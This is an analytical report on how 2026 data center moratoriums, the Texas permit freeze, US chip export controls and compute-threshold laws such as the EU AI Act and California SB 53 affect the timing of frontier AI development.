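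In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. But fuel cells also run on gas, and nobody had built the pipeline. The state land office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to get its first power in 2029. Several obstacles together would then have delayed a site meant to serve a leading developer by at least a year and a half.

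### The moratoriums of 2026

A moratorium is a temporary halt on approvals or construction, usually while officials write new rules. Local governments had imposed more than 300 on data centers by October 2026. Many of the early ones covered places where hardly anyone was building data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had none. In April, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Developers had planned less than 5 MW of data centers in the state, less than a hundredth of the capacity of a frontier site.

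In March, members of Congress introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which has not become law. It would cover expansions as well as new sites, according to *Resolved*, a briefing for debaters on the proposal. A ban on new sites alone would leave developers free to keep expanding their existing campuses, where they add much of their new capacity. *Resolved* also points out that state and local governments make most zoning and permit decisions, so Congress would probably have to create a federal approval process before it could withhold approval.

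New York began a one-year halt in July on data centers of 50 MW or more. That threshold exempts the server rooms of hospitals and banks but covers any site big enough for frontier training. According to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), Oregon had frozen projects on state land and on October 9 extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027.

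In the November 3 elections, several candidates who wanted a pause won. Amy Acton, the next governor of Ohio, supports a moratorium until data centers meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs. Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race in Georgia after calling for a pause on all new construction, and Democrats took control of the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia's main utility serves data centers. Thomas expects these governors to pause construction while they write rules, since none of them promised a permanent ban. Some will also need help from the other party, as in Ohio, where Republicans still control both chambers of the legislature. Acton hasn't said whether she would act by executive order.

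Before the election, Barkin and colleagues looked at 20 candidates for governor in ten states with a lot of planned data center capacity. Nine wanted a pause on new data centers and 11 wanted only conditions, with both parties split about evenly. Developers can meet conditions by paying for a grid upgrade, changing the cooling design or reaching an agreement with the town. They can't get a permit during a pause however much they spend, so a pause is much more likely to limit construction.

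### Texas stops and restarts

Texas matters more than any other state because it accounts for close to 30 percent of the capacity that Barkin and colleagues expect the US to add in 2028. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the Texas grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had an estimated 474 GW of connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The state's record demand is about 85 GW.

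Developers will not build all of the requested capacity. A request costs little compared with a data center, and some developers file one before they have land, money or a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of the Texas queue as phantom demand. Abbott ordered his audit partly to find out which projects were real, and developers who failed to disclose their owners, finances or water use could lose access to the grid, as Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

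The order set no deadline and was not a moratorium on development, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). Developers could keep building, but ERCOT stopped approving the first delivery of power to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, so many could not switch their sites on. In a presentation to regulators on August 20, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 sites that had completed every other step and would need this approval by the end of the year. Their combined demand was due to reach 6.6 GW over five years, so the halt affected only part of it in 2026. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could still connect.

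The audit might even help serious developers. It covers some 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of demand, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and any project that fails loses its place in ERCOT's main study of large new loads. Inside Climate News reported that ERCOT had already planned similar checks for the following months, so the governor mostly made them happen sooner. ERCOT had also reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers submit to show how a site will behave on the grid, and found only about 18 percent acceptable at first.

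On September 21, Abbott went further and blocked the main way for data centers to avoid relying on the grid. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air and construction stormwater permits, to stop approving data center projects until ERCOT had finished its review. Regulators did not apply the freeze consistently. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that two advocacy groups had found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. The commission then suspended permits it had allowed during the freeze and shut down its automated filing system, so developers had to apply on paper.

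Texas has since resumed issuing permits. Abbott's office told the commission on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune report reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror. The freeze lasted just under eight weeks. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that the commission had resumed permitting without showing anyone the results or explaining how it would use them.

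As of December 5, ERCOT had not published its findings. It is due to file two reports on December 10, one on community impacts and one on whether projects meet the rules for connecting. Regulators plan to discuss them on December 17. ERCOT said in August that its pause on switching on large sites would last until it had checked those projects, so the pause could outlast the permit freeze.

Permits may also stop again soon. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for Texans, as Bickerton (2026) reported in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans*. Abbott remains governor until January 19, and the legislature meets from January 12 to May 31. A freeze that began when Hinojosa took office would last more than four months if it ended with the session, or about seven if it continued until new laws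 took effect in late summer. She would need some Republican votes for those laws, because Republicans hold the state Senate 19 seats to 12.

Developers are seeking permits while they have time. Within days of the restart, Texas approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). Another 38 applications were pending, and Thomas thinks the state could approve 6 to 10 GW more before Hinojosa takes office.

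### Why the estimates disagree

As of the fall of 2026, local opposition had either hardly affected data center construction or was threatening two-fifths of everything developers had planned, depending on the estimate. These estimates mostly don't contradict each other because they measure very different things.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, found about $130 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. This total is hard to convert into computing power. A one-gigawatt site costs very roughly $10 billion without chips and $40 billion with them, so $130 billion could mean 13 GW or about 3 GW, depending on whether it includes chips. The total also includes blocked projects that developers later build elsewhere.

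SemiAnalysis reviewed individual projects and estimated in September that moratoriums would delay only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in restricted areas. Barkin and colleagues explain that most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the missing approval until the moratorium had ended. By October, the estimate of delayed capacity had risen to 2.3 GW across three projects, out of about 21 GW in restricted areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October figure excludes the Texas permit freeze, which was the largest restriction in the country at the time.

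In November, Barkin and colleagues estimated how much capacity due in 2028 was in states that might pause approvals. Their estimate was roughly 30 GW if every candidate who wanted a pause won, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidates won. They did not predict that all of this capacity would be late. The results from Texas, Ohio and Georgia put the exposed capacity much nearer to 30 GW, with about 19 GW in Texas alone.

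Cleanview's figure is the largest because Thomas counted all planned capacity, whatever year it was due, in the nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. That came to 158.6 GW, or 41 percent of the national total. Many of these projects have no customer yet, and some will never open regardless of what the governors do. Thomas notes that the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide is less exposed, since the candidates' pledges were about new construction.

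| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, first quarter | Value of projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| SemiAnalysis in September, from Barkin and colleagues | Capacity in restricted areas that faces delay | 1.5 of about 20 GW |
| SemiAnalysis in October, from Tom's Hardware | The same, without the Texas permit freeze | 2.3 of about 21 GW |
| Barkin and colleagues, November | Capacity due in 2028 in states that might pause | 5.7 to 30 GW |
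| Thomas, November | All planned capacity in nine states | 158.6 GW |

SemiAnalysis and Cleanview both sell data on this market, so neither is disinterested. Still, checking projects one by one is clearly the better way to measure how much delay a moratorium causes. Its weakness is that most of the 2026 evidence comes from local moratoriums, which are easier to avoid than a state's refusal to issue any air permits. About 11 percent of the capacity in restricted areas faced delay in October. The same share of 30 GW would be a little over 3 GW, but the share under statewide pauses is probably higher.

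### Turning gigawatts into months

A gigawatt figure means more when set against the pace of construction. Barkin and colleagues expect the US to add 62.2 GW in 2028, which is about 5.2 GW a month. Dividing the late capacity by that pace gives the delay in months of building:

months of building = late capacity ÷ (yearly additions ÷ 12)

| Capacity that opens late | Months of building at the 2028 pace |
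|---|---|
| 2.3 GW | 0.4 |
| 5.7 GW | 1.1 |
| 30 GW | 5.8 |

If all the capacity in the milder election scenario were late, the delayed capacity would equal about one month of national construction, or about six months in the harsher scenario. Even with 30 GW missing, the US would add 32 GW in 2028, slightly less than the 38 GW SemiAnalysis expects for 2027, so construction would stop speeding up for a year.

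A second Texas freeze would probably cause a national delay of much less than six months. Suppose it lasted from January 19 to the end of May and delayed every Texas project due in 2028 by the full 4.3 months. With 30 percent of national additions in Texas, the national delay would be about 1.3 months. If the freeze lasted until late August, the delay would be about 2.2 months. Both figures are upper limits, because some projects already have their permits and others have slack in their schedules.

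The calculation works only if both numbers come from the same source. Dividing Cleanview's 158.6 GW by SemiAnalysis's yearly additions gives a delay of two and a half years. That result is meaningless because Cleanview counts projects that SemiAnalysis doesn't expect to open in 2028, or ever. Forecasts of how much capacity the US will add in 2026 also differ. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW, while the research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW.

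### Why the effect on frontier training could be smaller

A month of lost construction is not a month of lost progress in AI, partly because training compute also grows in other ways. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, and a permit freeze doesn't stop a developer from putting new chips into an old building. On SemiAnalysis's figures, the US adds about 121 GW from 2026 through 2028, so losing 30 GW would remove a quarter of it. If training compute fell by a quarter but continued to grow fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for recent years, developers would reach each later level about two months late. With slower growth of 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be almost four months. (The loss of compute would be somewhat more than a quarter, because the missing buildings would have held the newest chips.)

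Frontier developers are also likely to lose proportionally less capacity than other data center users. Data centers serve banks, video services and government agencies as well as AI companies, and much of the AI capacity answers users' questions instead of training models. When space is short, the companies that expect to gain the most from it can outbid the rest. A developer can also protect a training run by making its own customers wait or pay more, though it would give up revenue that funds later runs.

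Developers can also move abroad. SemiAnalysis expects more than 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027, so at least 12 GW of that would be outside the US. Moving is practical mainly for developers who already have a second site under way. Getting from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so a company that starts looking abroad after losing a permit may wait longer than the moratorium lasts. Export controls on chips, which the next section covers, also limit where American developers can build.

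### Why it could be larger

Frontier developers depend on the largest sites, which are the hardest to replace because many places have 50 MW to spare but very few have a gigawatt. Developers can spread a training run over many small sites, but this requires fast connections between them and makes the work more complicated.

Some of these large sites still lack permits for most of their power. Vantage Data Centers is building a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, and has started construction on all ten buildings. Its power supplier has a permit for gas engines with 709 MW of capacity, less than half of what the campus needs. The rest depends on a second permit, for 2.6 GW, which Thomas thinks the supplier will probably get before Governor Abbott leaves office.

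Anthropic is in a more difficult position at a campus about an hour south of Dallas. The builder, Nexus Data Centers, has told regulators that the site's power plant will not connect to any utility, so the plant has to supply all of the campus's 1.6 GW. Nexus has an air permit for only about 490 MW, and the state had not approved its second application by mid-November. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus borrow $15 billion, but Nexus still needs the second permit.

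If the full 1.6 GW opened late, it would set national construction back by about nine days at the 2028 pace, but Anthropic could have to run a training job on fewer chips or rent compute from a competitor. A rival could still keep the frontier on schedule, though that is less likely if one state's freeze affects several leading developers at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, all have large projects in Texas that depend on air permits.

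The effect of a permit freeze also depends on enforcement, because a freeze delays developers who wait for approval more than those who build without it. Thomas found from satellite images that SpaceX had begun installing gas turbines at its campus near Brownsville before it had a permit. The state then approved 35 temporary turbines there, with about 750 MW of capacity, in the same week that permits resumed.

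### Legal delay and ordinary delay

Data centers often open late for reasons unrelated to law. In the spring of 2026, several news outlets claimed that half of the US capacity due that year had been canceled or delayed. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the claim to a Bloomberg article about shortages of electrical parts, which used Sightline's finding that only 5 of the 12 GW due in 2026 was under construction. They countered that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. Their forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1 percent for sites that large cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that others build to rent out.

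Despite delays, Sightline found that developers had brought a record of nearly 6 GW of data center capacity online in 2025, and that those who had signed contracts for power and equipment early were still opening sites quickly, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

A data center project in New Jersey ran late for ordinary reasons. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW to the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers extended that to six months, and installing the cooling equipment extended it to 10 or 11. Knuhtsen and colleagues call this very fast by the industry's standards. If the town had imposed a two-month moratorium during that time, a careless analyst might have attributed the whole delay to the law.

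Legal delay is the time between when a site would have opened with its approval in hand and when it opens. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gas plant needs an air permit, which normally takes 6 months, and turbines, which take 20 months to arrive. A two-month freeze on permits moves the permit to month 8 but doesn't delay the plant, provided that the developer can prepare the site in the 12 months before the turbines arrive. If the developer already has the turbines, the same freeze delays the plant by two months. Equipment shortages therefore hide some of the effect of a moratorium, and moratoriums will cause longer delays if equipment becomes easier to get.

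That may already be happening with on-site power. SemiAnalysis counted firm orders for 75 GW of equipment to power AI data centers behind the meter, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. It also warned that turning an order into a working plant takes a long time and that a lot can go wrong. As the equipment arrives, more projects will lack only an air permit.

In Texas, however, Thomas found that on-site gas plants with 24 GW of capacity had permits by mid-November, but only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. The rest was waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead, not for the state. If Hinojosa stops new permits in January, frontier developers can still take over one of these sites instead of waiting for a new permit.

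## Export controls on chips as a test of restricted compute

US export controls on chips are better evidence of how a lasting shortage of compute affects AI development than permit freezes, which last only weeks or months. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, which have skilled researchers and plenty of electricity. The controls are the closest thing to an experiment in withholding compute by law. Their effects are hard to isolate because officials have repeatedly changed the rules, many chips got through, and we can't observe how AI development in China would have gone without them.

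### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold for requiring a license is 4,800.

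BIS also restricts the machines that print the smallest circuits and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. While the ban on chips stops China from buying compute now, these restrictions make it harder for China to produce its own later.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for chips above the threshold with fast links to other chips, and for advanced chipmaking tools |
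| October 2023 | End of the link-speed test; license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and on more tools |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| July 2025 | Promise to grant H20 licenses |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip |
| November 2026 | Controls on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |

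Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing chips that barely complied. After October 2022 it sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips. The 2023 rule ended those sales by changing the parameters that define a restricted chip, and it required notice of exports just below the limit, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then made the H20, which does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, so it is good at running trained models. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

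The H200 is a much bigger concession, because it does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials reviewed each license application instead of presuming they would refuse it. Exports to China could not exceed half the number sold to US customers, and a US laboratory had to test samples. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

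Few of these chips reached China. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but its records list them as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as still negligible in July, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinizing them. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25, and has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that quarter's sales equal about 80,000 chips.

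The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026 and closes a gap that Chinese developers had used for years. Sending a chip to Malaysia did not count as exporting it to China, so a Chinese company could rent it over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

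### How much compute China has

Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, worked out how much computing equipment the units could cool, and used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the interval would be about 12 percent. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

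China's compute comes from several sources, so a single site is weak evidence of the national total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Chinese companies also rent foreign compute equivalent to about 1 million H100s, and could rent the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a South China Morning Post story. The rental forecast predates the November rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the server and cooling, 1.5 GW would power about 1.1 million H100s.

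| Source | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Rented foreign compute in 2026 | 1 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China | About 1.1 million |
| Licensed H200s, August to October 2026 | About 80,000 |
| *Nvidia's production in 2026, for comparison* | *23 million* |

These rows suggest that Chinese developers get at least as much compute from foreign chips as from domestic ones. They don't add up to a national total, because some are a year's production and others are a stock, and the table leaves out older chips and smaller Chinese chipmakers.

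Estimates of the overall US advantage range from fivefold to ninefold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the lowest figure, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the highest. The writer Dan Wang puts it at about sevenfold in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Several Chinese developers have said that the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations, and Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said that serving customers used up most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount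 to research. Huawei executives have been more optimistic and say that domestic chipmakers have largely overcome the controls, but Huawei has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the replacement chips.

### The gap between models

Analysts measure the gap between US and Chinese models by choosing a level of performance on a benchmark or combined index, then counting the months between the first US model and the first Chinese model to reach it. Using this method, Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

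Recent estimates are similar. Wang puts the US developers' lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the gap could reach nine months now that Washington is cutting off more sources of compute. The AI Futures Project has expected only three to six months. These estimates don't show that the gap has widened, because they use different methods and an increase from seven months to eight or nine is well within the past range.

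The gap in capability can grow even if the gap in months stays constant. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time falls to three and a half months, the same lag reduces that to a quarter. The measure also relies on public models, so it misses any stronger model that a US developer keeps for internal use. A Chinese developer that trains heavily for well-known benchmarks will look closer to the frontier than it is.

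### From less compute to slower progress

A rough prediction follows from the growth rates of training compute (fivefold a year) and algorithmic efficiency (3.5-fold), which together make effective compute grow 17.5-fold a year. If a follower has the same algorithms and the same growth, its lag in years is:

lag = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(17.5)

A sevenfold gap in compute gives a delay of 0.68 years, or about eight months. Fivefold and ninefold gaps give seven and nine months. The result is close to the observed lag, and it explains why a large shortage of chips produces only a modest delay. It is also much shorter than the two to three years that CNAS estimated in 2024 for developers without newer chips.

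The agreement is partly luck, because the formula needs the gap between the leading developers, which can differ from the gap between countries. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent, which gives a ratio similar to the national one. But if China concentrated its chips in one project, it could come much closer to the frontier than the national totals suggest.

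Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese developers to limited capital as well as US export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. If spending accounts for a factor of four in a sevenfold compute gap, the controls and everything else account for the remaining factor of 1.75, which corresponds to a lag of a little over two months.

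That estimate could be too low, since Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. Another approach is to compare how much computing the same money buys. Epoch AI estimates that, on paper, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Huawei chip due at the end of 2026. A developer with a fixed budget forced to switch from the B300 to the Huawei chip would fall about five months behind. Both calculations are crude, but they suggest that the controls probably explain two to five months of the roughly eight-month gap.

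Comparing the gap before and after the controls doesn't show how they affected China's progress, because other things changed too. In August 2022, before the controls, Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, which roughly matched the original GPT-3 some 26 months after OpenAI had described it. The gap is now much shorter, but Chinese companies invested far more in language models after ChatGPT appeared, and they had several ways to soften the effect of the controls.

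### How Chinese developers kept up

Many Chinese companies still had chips from before the rules tightened. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that surprised American developers in late 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In May 2025 Tencent's president said that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Huawei also stockpiled parts. Its main chip in 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stockpile in 2026. Stockpiles delay the effect of a control by a few years, so early evidence understates that effect.

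Smuggling is harder to measure, but trade statistics suggest there is a lot of it. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping there. Some mismatch is normal because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. But the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. Licensed H200s can't explain these shipments, because the January policy covered only exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

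Renting was mostly legal until November, so companies didn't need to hide it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strictly enforcing rules against renting and smuggling and ending H200 licenses would double the US advantage in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By the formula above, that would add about three months to China's lag. Rhodium considers a muddled compromise more likely than this. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

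China's domestic chips have helped less with training models than with running them. Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If these were Huawei's 910C chips, running at 30 percent of their rated speed, they could do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That is less than a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but close to the amount used for many current frontier models.

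Horinger could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks on the same assumption, so the controls do not stop a Chinese developer from training one large model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more generally that controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than any individual training run. The shortage affects other uses of compute, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, which is what Lin complained about.

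Better algorithms make a chip shortage less limiting, and the shortage gave Chinese developers a strong reason to look for them. DeepSeek's models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which cuts the compute per token. But US developers can also adopt published methods and run them on more chips. Efficiency therefore shortens the lag without removing it, an assumption already built into the formula.

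Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of stronger US models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the text in a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. The data would be far more useful in post-training, where a small set of good worked answers can replace many expensive experiments.

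Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, wants the government to disrupt the practice and tighten the chip controls. US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. If it saves several, the lag from scarce compute alone would be longer than the benchmarks indicate.

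### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

The best-known argument against the controls is that they create a protected market for Huawei. A Chinese company that could buy Nvidia chips would have little reason to use Huawei's worse hardware and unreliable software. Without that option, its orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips, and its engineers fix the software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the US should compete for this market, which would also benefit Nvidia.

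Export controls may have increased demand for Huawei's AI chips, and the company is on course to nearly double production in 2026. But the Chinese government was subsidizing a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and more orders don't quickly solve Huawei's main problems. It can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its manufacturer can't buy the machines needed to make the most advanced circuits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

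The argument is stronger over a longer period. Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 show how much depends on Chinese production:

| US advantage in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict controls | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Even if the critics are entirely right, and production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under looser ones, the US advantage would be fivefold by 2030 in both cases. Strict controls would also have kept the gap wider in the years before. They could still backfire later if Huawei's plan to stack circuits vertically succeeds in the 2030s.

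### A lag is not a delay of the frontier

The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, but they have not delayed when the first developer anywhere reaches a given capability. The leading developers were American, and the law left them free to buy all the chips they could afford, so the rival condition, one of the four conditions for delaying the frontier, was unmet from the start. The controls may have helped American developers a little, since Nvidia can make only so many chips and those it can't sell to China go to other customers.

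The same loss of compute would probably slow the leaders more than it slowed China. A follower can copy published methods, train on the answers of stronger models and rent chips where the law doesn't apply. If every developer lost six-sevenths of its compute, nobody would have a stronger model to copy, and algorithms might improve more slowly. In the extreme case where algorithms stopped improving, developers whose compute grew fivefold a year would need more than 14 months to make up the sevenfold loss, instead of eight.

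If US developers alone lost the compute, the delay to the frontier would probably be at most about eight months, the length of their lead. It could be somewhat longer, because Chinese developers would no longer have newer American models to learn from.

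## Duties that apply to large models before and during training

Newer AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, much as export controls use computing power to decide which chips a company may sell abroad. Legal duties apply to a model once its training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶. None of these laws limits the size of a model, so a developer that crosses a threshold can keep training as long as it meets the duties.

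### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models without burdening universities and small companies, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. Training compute is a convenient substitute for those tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training, a regulator can verify it afterward, and only well-funded companies can afford large amounts of it. The paper recommends using a threshold only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute does not track every risk.

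President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of compute. Developers would have had to delay training such a model until they had a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the state laws that followed left out these requirements.

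### What it takes to cross each threshold

Training compute in floating-point operations (C) is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 111 billion parameters (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 × 10¹²)).

| Training tokens | Parameters at 10²⁵ FLOP | Parameters at 10²⁶ FLOP |
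|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 333 billion | 3.3 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 36 trillion | 46 billion | 463 billion |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds. Grok 4's training compute was 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward N. A trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold.

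The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By this method, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would cross the EU threshold in about three days and the US threshold in about a month.

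### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold | In force | Main duties for the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2, 2025; enforced since August 2, 2026 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days |
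| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 1, 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The EU also has a lower tier. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

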